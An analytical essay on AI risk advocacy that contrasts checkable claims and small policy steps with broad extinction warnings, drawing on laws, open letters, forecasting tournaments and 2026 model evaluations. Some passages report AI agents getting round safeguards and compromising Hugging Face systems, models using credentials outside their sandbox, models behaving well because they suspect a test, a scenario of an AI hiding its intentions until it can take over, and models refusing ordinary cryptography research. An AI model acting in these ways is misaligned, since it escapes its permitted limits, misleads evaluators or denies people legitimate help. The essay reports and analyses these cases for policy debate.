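# Checkable Claims and Small Steps, or Broad Public Warnings: Two Strategies for AI Risk Advocacy

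## Two ways to argue that AI is dangerous

AI risk advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public to guard against serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly killing everyone, but they disagree about how to say so. Some make limited claims that an opponent could check, and ask for measures that a government could adopt this year. Others say plainly that AI may kill everyone and ask for a proportionate response, usually a halt to AI development.

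The disagreement matters when time or space is short. An advocate with ten minutes in a legislator's office can discuss a safety incident at a named company and a bill that would make companies report such incidents, or warn about extinction. An advocate with one paragraph in a newspaper faces the same choice, with less room for qualifications.

### Claims and asks

That choice bundles together two decisions, how much to claim and how much to ask for, and the answers need not match.

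A *checkable claim* is specific enough that people who disagree about it can agree in advance on what observation would show it to be true or false. A *broad warning* is a public statement that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually without a mechanism, date or test. An *ask* is a measure, such as a law, a test or a halt, that an advocate requests from a named actor. It is a *small step* if that actor can carry it out soon, at modest cost, and under powers it has or could easily get.

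Advocates who make large claims often ask for large steps, but there are examples of all four combinations of large or narrow claims with large or small steps. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, pairs a narrow claim with a small step. It requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in the mid-2025 version, according to a California State Assembly analysis. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reports that the groups pressing the governor to sign it argued that policymakers had noticed the problems with social media too late, and asked for "basic transparency measures". The case for the law rests on the claim that developers have serious incidents that officials would otherwise hear of late or never, and a few years of reports should show whether that is true.

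In 2026 the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois started from equally specific facts and asked for far more. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, cited reports that OpenAI agents had got round safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It added that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. On that basis the lawmakers called for a pact under which rival companies would pace development together, with third parties verifying, until safety research catches up. (A ban that takes effect once a model passes a measured capability would be a purer case. The lawmakers used a threshold as evidence and did not make it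 a trigger.)

A broad warning can also come with modest, specific requests. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), written by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". Its four requests would fit an ordinary employment dispute. It asks companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, let staff raise concerns openly, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

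The fourth combination is the familiar one, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a treaty to stop it from being built.

| | Small ask | Large ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow claim** | Developers have serious incidents, so make them report those incidents to the state (California's SB 53, 2025) | Named agents broke out of named safeguards, so companies should slow down together under outside verification (state lawmakers' pact, 2026) |
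| **Broad claim** | AI could end in human extinction, so protect employees who report risks (*A Right to Warn*, 2024) | Superintelligence would kill everyone, so halt its development by treaty (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025) |

### From concrete problems to a call for prohibition

In 2016 many AI researchers wanted to keep extinction out of the conversation. *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) is a recorded interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In it, Conn recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and seeing researchers repeatedly stand up to insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

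One of Conn's two guests was Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, who had just co-written a paper that tried to make long-term worries respectable by making them concrete. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot:

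- The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, and so collect its reward for a clean room.
- It has to learn from a supervisor who can check its work only now and then.
- While experimenting with mopping strategies, it must not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

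Amodei and colleagues thought that invoking extreme scenarios "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", though they did not deny those scenarios. Olah (2016) made the same complaint to a wider readership in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. The paper by Amodei and colleagues proposes experiments to other machine learning researchers and makes no political demands.

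The tone had changed seven years later, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Its main text does not contain the word "extinction", although people remember it as an extinction warning. The signatories wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and raised their other concerns as questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also proposed lesser measures that have received less attention than the pause: new regulators, tracking of large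 pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

The explicit extinction warning came on 30 May 2023, in a 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

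The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is odd as advocacy because it makes a claim but asks for almost nothing. Calling something a "global priority" commits nobody to any action. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that this was deliberate. He said a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and that a brief statement could be signed by people who disagreed about which risks were serious and what to do about them. The preamble gives another purpose, "common knowledge", meaning that experts who held such fears would learn how many others shared them. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

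In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is explicit about both its claim and its demands. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the policies they want. Leading countries would sign a treaty against further AI progress, inspectors would monitor any large collection of the chips used for training, and governments would ban research that makes training cheaper. As a last resort, enforcement against a country that refused would include bombing its data centres, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the regime to last for decades.

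MIRI's technical staff then drafted the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles, the first of which prohibits signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft would require monitoring of any training run that uses more than 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations and ban any that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup>. A very broad warning can therefore come with a very exact demand, and an inspector could apply this one more easily than the one in the pause letter.

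The month after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stand until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 sentence, it makes a demand and gives no reason. Extinction comes up only in the accompanying material, as the last item in a list that starts with economic displacement. That may have helped attract signatories, who included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the Duke of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's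 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000. Even how much the statement demanded was open to argument. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed it and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Broad warnings and sweeping demands have both since returned to the front pages. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports a warning from two Anthropic researchers, and Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls for a ban.

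### Audiences

The people who signed these documents do not divide neatly into two camps. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call for prohibition. In between, they endorsed *A Right to Warn* and defended a California bill, SB 1047, as the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Some of this variation reflects changing opinions, though much of it is probably because they were addressing different audiences.

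Researchers want a mechanism and an experiment, while legislators need something to vote on. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* reports that members of both houses of Congress asked the institute which concrete proposals would help. MIRI distinguished easier laws that could serve as stepping stones from harder ones that would address the core of the problem, and admitted that it had much more to offer on the harder ones. Officials who will have to administer a rule need definitions they can apply to a specific company at a specific time.

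The Center for AI Safety, which issued the extinction statement, recommends a gentler message for the general public. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* advises speakers to start from shared values and real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives, to avoid hyperbole, and to leave the listener some hope. Speakers need not hide the worst case, and the guide recommends calling it "human extinction" rather than using the jargon "existential risk".

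Audience also shapes where advocates work. For most of its history, the movement has worked from the inside by placing people in AI companies, government offices and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff away from leading laboratories. It also reports that some of these gains proved fragile, as President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act.

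Public campaigning is newer and smaller. Groups such as PauseAI hold protests, and in 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in Transformer that this kind of pressure suits a fast-moving and unpredictable technology. Their argument became somewhat stronger when technology investors and executives put more than $100 million into a network of political committees to back pro-AI candidates. The writer Anton Leicht expects campaigning to backfire. He thinks crude slogans will take over the movement, which will then confuse the policy debate and embarrass the reasonable organisations associated with it. Both sides fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States.

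Inside work naturally suits checkable claims and small steps, and public campaigning suits broad warnings and large demands, but these pairings are not fixed. The industry leaders whom Hendrycks persuaded to speak publicly had already been voicing their fears in private, and a street protest can demand a small step such as an incident-reporting law.

### Three yardsticks

Standards for success differ because audiences differ. *Credibility* is how much an audience believes a particular speaker on a particular matter. *Policy uptake* is whether the requested measure, or something close to it, becomes a law, a regulation or a company's practice. *Trust in experts* is the public's general and lasting willingness to rely on a profession or institution. An advocate can do well on one and badly on another. A frightening speech might win a vote this spring but discredit its speaker in ten years,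 while a career of careful, accurate testimony might change no law. Trust in experts is the hardest to manage because one scientist's bad forecast may also reduce trust in others who never made it.

### Who favours which

Alexander's review describes a split among people who take extinction seriously. The incrementalists, of whom he is one, put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent and are unsure what to do. They want to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and pay for research, so that society is ready to act when the danger is easier to see. He puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99 percent and says that MIRI thinks the incremental programme would offer almost no protection. Each group says what it believes and also thinks its own message is more persuasive to the people it needs to reach. The incrementalists expect moderation to preserve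 their access to government, industry and universities, while MIRI expects a public tired of focus-grouped language to respond to people who speak without hedging.

Yudkowsky sees little value in anything short of an effective treaty that shuts AI down. In remarks reproduced in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he said that without such a treaty, anything the book achieved would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". His colleagues are slightly more flexible. In a footnote, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against taking smaller steps first, but adds that the institute is working on proposals for governments that want to take them anyway.

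Other critics reject the extinction claim itself, so how best to deliver it doesn't matter to them. Some of the sceptics in Roose's 2023 article thought the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the latest round of warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. His main objection is analytic and treats risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. The exposure in an extinction warning is enormous because it includes every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But more mundane losses are far more likely, and the hazard is defined only as "AI", which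 Benthall considers too imprecise for a claim of that size.

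## What makes a claim about AI risk checkable

Benthall's complaint that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard raises the question of how precise a claim must be for an opponent to check it. A similar problem existed in 2020, when many AI developers had published ethical principles but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten mechanisms to help, including outside audits, "red team" exercises that attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for people who report safety problems, shared records of incidents, and exact accounting of the computing power a project uses.

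"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) counts a claim as verifiable if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. That broad standard suited the paper's aim of getting developers to provide more evidence, but almost any statement about the world meets it, including the claim that AI will kill everyone. Two people who already disagree about a danger need a stricter standard, because each can usually read new evidence as support for what they already thought.

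### The four parts

A claim is checkable in the stricter sense if it has four parts:

- an *observable outcome*, meaning an event or behaviour that both sides would recognise if they saw it;
- a *date or condition* that fixes when, or under what circumstances, to look;
- a *measure*, meaning a rule for turning what people see into a result;
- a *judge* that both sides accept, which may be a person, an institution or a procedure such as running a piece of code.

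A 2022 wager between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky had all four. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly smooth progress and had been arguing with Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon be settled, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. In *IMO Challenge Bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that he put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

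Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. The two-day exam should therefore have moved an onlooker with no initial preference between them to odds of about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, at least on how fast AI would learn mathematics.

### Four claims, graded

Most claims about AI risk do worse than the wager on at least one part. A measured rate from a safety test comes closest to matching it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

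The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is far too large to be luck. Thirty scenarios per model would be enough to show it, with about twelve violations for one model and one for the other. If the scenarios are independent, Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 per model to distinguish the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent from chance. The figures therefore support the claim that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this test, but not that it behaves better than Opus 5.5.

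The weakness is that Anthropic built the model, designed the test and reported the score. Outside evaluators help, though they are seldom fully independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR (2026) lets readers see possible sources of bias by disclosing at the top of its summary that METR worked under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the final version.

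The remaining two claims are about extinction. One is the September 2026 warning's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. The other is the slogan "AI could kill us all".

| Claim | Observable outcome | Date or condition | Measure | Accepted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios | Yes | Yes, a weakened sandbox | Yes, the share of scenarios | In part, as Anthropic ran the test |
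| An AI will reach gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the medal score | Yes, expert graders |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade | Yes, though nobody would be left to record it | Yes | No, since one outcome cannot confirm a percentage | No |
| "AI could kill us all" | The same | No | No | No |

The slogan that AI could kill everyone isn't checkable because of the word "could". It would be true even if the chance were one in a billion, and people's survival would not disprove it. People can still debate it sensibly by asking how an AI would kill everyone and what would stop it, but they can't set a date by which the disagreement will be settled.

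A claim needs more than a date to be checkable. In *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The forecast is now due, but Anthropic did not say how to test whether a model matches a Nobel laureate in biology, for example, or who would judge. Two people could therefore look at the same model and disagree about whether the company was right.

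### Ten quiet years

The 10 percent estimate is hard to check because it allows for the event either happening or not happening by the deadline, though having a number and a deadline makes it look more checkable than the slogan.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent per decade and another puts it at 1 percent. An onlooker finds them equally credible. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by the ratio of the two, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

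odds after = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.99) = 1 × 0.909

Odds of 0.909 to 1 work out at about 48:52. The onlooker has waited ten years and moved by two percentage points.

Waiting longer adds evidence very slowly. Each further decade without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 1.1. Reaching 20 to 1, a common benchmark for strong evidence, takes a little over 31 decades, assuming the risk per decade never changes. If the catastrophe happens before then, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

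A more extreme forecast would be easier to check. If one person gave extinction within the decade a 95 percent chance and another gave it 1 percent, a single decade without extinction would favor the second forecast by about 20 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.05). MIRI is about as confident as the first person, but only about what happens once somebody builds superintelligence, so ten years without superintelligence wouldn't test its claim. The September estimate of "more than 10 percent" covers anything from 11 percent to near certainty.

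The usual way of scoring forecasters is little help with rare events. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10 percent when the true chance is 1 percent scores, on average, (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 higher than one who gives the true chance. Saying 60 percent about a fair coin adds 0.01. Overstating the chance of a rare disaster tenfold therefore raises the score less than being slightly wrong about a coin, so a good record on elections and wars is very little evidence that a forecaster's 10 percent estimate for a rare disaster is accurate.

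### Do such numbers belong in policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the ways someone might justify a probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI, or similar events, to count. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and physics, but no comparably strong theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling in numerical form when no derivation supports it. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that citizens cannot examine an estimate of about 10 percent that rests only on what several experts feel.

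Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts as much against a confident estimate of 0.01 percent as against one of 10 percent, so it does not show that the risk is small. They concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

One reply is that a government cannot avoid relying on some estimate of the risk. If it lets development go ahead, it is acting as though the risk is low enough to accept, whether or not an official writes down a figure. That seems right, and it helps explain why people keep asking for estimates, but it doesn't make those estimates more reliable.

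Forecasters can split an unresolvable question into nearer ones. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20 percent and thinks there is an even chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030. They might put the chance of extinction at 25 percent if the sign appears and 15 percent if it doesn't, which averages to 20. The distant question stays open, but in 2030 the forecaster should move to one of those two figures, and everyone can see whether they do.

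The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3 percent chance. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave it 0.38 percent, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

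For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The participants spent weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change somebody's mind. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would find evidence that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

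One point in twenty is small for a question that two hostile camps chose for the purpose, but it is better than waiting. The institute has also checked its tournament forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists had given it 8.6 percent. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute did not find that the forecasters with the best near-term records agreed about extinction, so everyone else can't simply defer to them.

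Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the headline number. Splitting it up has not yet produced a replacement, but it does show advocates which nearer-term claims to make. For example, "METR will find by 2030 that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown" could be shown to be wrong, unlike an estimate of 10 percent per decade.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

Demonstrating some dangers in public makes them worse. In December 2026 the largest AI companies had to make a claim about one such danger, which involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private.

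On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Those operators already faced a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at the two firms, working separately on unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and said they had consulted the government closely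 on what to reveal and when.

On the four parts, this claim does poorly. "Weaknesses" in "some of the cryptography" could mean anything from a modest shortcut to a complete break, and officials' descriptions did not settle which. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), an NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that the NSA and two other agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread one. (The two can both be true, if the danger is serious but only a few states could exploit it.)

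The claim gains most from who judged it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, telling journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse added that it concerned algorithms now in use, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. His agency has the expertise to judge the discovery and does not sell AI models. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA when asked who had made it. Martin does not report how the British agency reached its conclusion, so its confirmation adds support, but less than a second laboratory's result would.

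Outsiders can check more when researchers publish their work. A post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), distinguished between two kinds of attack that Anthropic had announced in the summer. One was a full attack on a weaker version of a signature scheme called HAWK, which ran in a few hours. Anthropic could release the code, and anyone could run it to confirm that it recovered the secret keys. The other was a subtler speed-up against AES, a widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof helps there, but experts still have to read the theorem to make sure it means what people think it means.

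People can sometimes check a claim even when its details are secret. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum algorithm that could break one widely used form of encryption with only 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Experts had thought it would take at least twenty times as many. Google kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure for convincing others that you have something without showing it to them. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that the same procedure could "prove" false claims, including that the attack would work with none of the basic logical operations that any such algorithm needs. Google corrected the proof in April. The algorithm itself stayed secret for only a few days.

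That was embarrassing for Google, but it is also a good example of checking. Ryan's team could find the error because Google had given outsiders something to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar. It would have helped, and been much simpler, to publish a digital fingerprint of the full technical report at the time and the report itself once the danger had passed. Anyone could then have confirmed that the companies knew in December 2026 what they later said they knew.

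As a remedy, both companies moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Outsiders can check part of this next summer, because any computer that connects to a server can find out which kinds of encryption it supports. The switch is also expensive, which makes it less likely to be a publicity stunt.

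Officials could act on a claim that the public could not test because governments already wanted the remedy. They had planned this migration for fear of quantum computers. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems after the discovery, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that the date was not optional. If the companies had exaggerated, the world would have finished a planned upgrade early. An advocate who wanted to halt AI development based on secret evidence would need far more than two agencies' assurances.

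Secrecy may also leave fewer people able to assess future secret claims. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), a protest by a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that AI models had begun refusing ordinary academic work in cryptography that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he fears that restrictions will stifle independent research in the field and give the NSA what it has wanted for half a century.

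### Checkable and important are different things

A critic might object that this standard is too strict, because the claims that are easiest to check are seldom the ones that matter most. If advocates discuss only what they can measure, they will talk about sandbox violations, and the public will conclude that sandbox violations are the whole problem.

Anthropic's own documents give this objection some support, because the company measures a great deal but states its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, rates severe hidden misalignment, meaning that a model secretly has harmful goals across many situations, as "very unlikely". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attached no figure to either rating,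 so readers can check the incidents but not whether they justified the change.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary by a blogger who follows these releases closely, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". His example was a test of whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts with dangerous biology. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of its next biological threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Without a conditional commitment, meaning a statement in advance of what result would cross the threshold, a developer can take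 precise measurements and still be free to decide either way.

Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did so well that METR would have needed harder tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The part of the assessment most relevant to danger therefore again depended on judgement.

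The model may also have suspected that it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same fall from 39 to 3.1 percent as a model that has become safer. The claim about the rate would then be true and checkable, but people would be wrong to feel reassured by it.

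None of this makes the broad claim easier to test, and some advocates argue that nothing could test it in time. They think an AI capable of taking over would behave well until it was sure of winning, so the first clear sign of danger would come too late to stop it. Anthropic acknowledged a milder version of this problem when it wrote that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

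This may be true, and if it is, demanding checkable evidence before acting amounts to deciding never to act. But supporters of this argument do not always accept its implications. If the worried and the unworried both expect good behaviour, then seeing it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence for either view. The same is true of bad behaviour, to the extent that it is equally likely on both views. An advocate who cites a sandbox escape as proof of the danger has given up the claim that there will be no signs, and should then count a fall in escapes as at least slightly reassuring, unless there is reason to think that the model had detected the test.

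Researchers can investigate that last possibility by making tests more realistic, or by comparing how a model behaves when it voices suspicion with how it behaves when it does not. Ten years ago Amodei and colleagues could only illustrate cheating with an imaginary cleaning robot. Laboratories now count how often real models cheat. Some claims that sound uncheckable today will also become checkable, and advocates will have to support the others with arguments about mechanisms.

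## What makes a policy request small, and what small requests have achieved

An official who accepts that AI models sometimes escape their sandboxes still needs to know what to do about it. A small step needs an actor with the power to take it, a modest cost, a near date, and some way for outsiders to tell whether the actor complied.

California's incident-reporting rule has all five features. A state statute requires AI developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, which takes some staff time, and the attorney general can take them to court if they don't. A plea to "take AI safety seriously" requires even less effort, but nobody in particular has to act on it, and a company could agree to it without changing its behaviour. MIRI's draft treaty sets exact limits, but no single government has the power to bring it about.

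The same cost is a heavier burden for some companies than for others. A $1 million audit could bankrupt a start-up, but it would add only 0.1% to the expenses of a company that spends $1 billion on a training run.

### Muddling through and small wins

The case for small steps is much older than AI safety. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". *Muddling Through*, a page of University of Utah course notes, summarizes both. In the "root" method, officials settle their goals first, then look for the best means of reaching them, and try to take every important factor into account. In the "branch" method, they compare a limited number of policies and work out what they value as they choose. They knowingly leave out some possible outcomes, alternatives and values, and rely more on successive comparisons than on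 theory. Lindblom thought officials mostly used the branch method and were right to do so for complex problems.

His test of a good policy is the part of his argument most useful to AI risk advocates. Under the root method, a policy is good if it is the best means to an agreed end, while the branch method requires only that people agree on the policy, even if their ends differ. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears bank fraud can both support incident reports without settling who is right about AI. They could otherwise wait a long time for an answer, since decades without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for a 1 percent forecast over a 10 percent one.

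The weakness of muddling through is that it relies on learning from mistakes, which people can do only if they survive them. Officials who leave out some possible outcomes will tend to leave out unprecedented ones, such as human extinction.

Lindblom wrote about how governments decide. Karl Weick, who studied organisations at Cornell, reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Small Wins* (1984). He objected to describing social problems at their largest because doing so raises arousal, the psychological term for alertness and tension. Moderate arousal helps people perform, but too much narrows their attention and makes them fall back on the response they learned first. On difficult tasks, the harm sets in sooner. Alarm therefore suits people who already know what to do. Few officials have a rehearsed response to superintelligence, so on Weick's theory a frightening message would make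 them worse at inventing one.

His remedy was the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One of his examples is William Ruckelshaus, who became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s with a mandate to clean up the whole environment. Ruckelshaus found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him take legal action against cities for polluting water, and on the agency's first day he announced five major lawsuits. Air pollution was more visible, but he could win quickly on water, and that early progress helped the agency achieve a long run of successes.

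Weick thought that each win made another more likely, because it attracts allies and money and shows people where the resistance is. He also thought small wins were harder to undo, and explained why with a borrowed fable in which someone has to count out 1,000 sheets of paper while other people keep interrupting. If they count straight through, one interruption can make them lose count of 999 sheets. If they make piles of 100, they have to recount at most nine piles and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. If they also make piles of ten, they have to recount at most 27 items. A change of government is an interruption of this kind, so several finished measures should survive it better than one grand plan that is nearly done.

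American AI policy supports this only in part. The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order were small and completed, but they ended when the next president withdrew the order, which he could do on his own. A statute is harder to undo, because that takes another vote or a court ruling.

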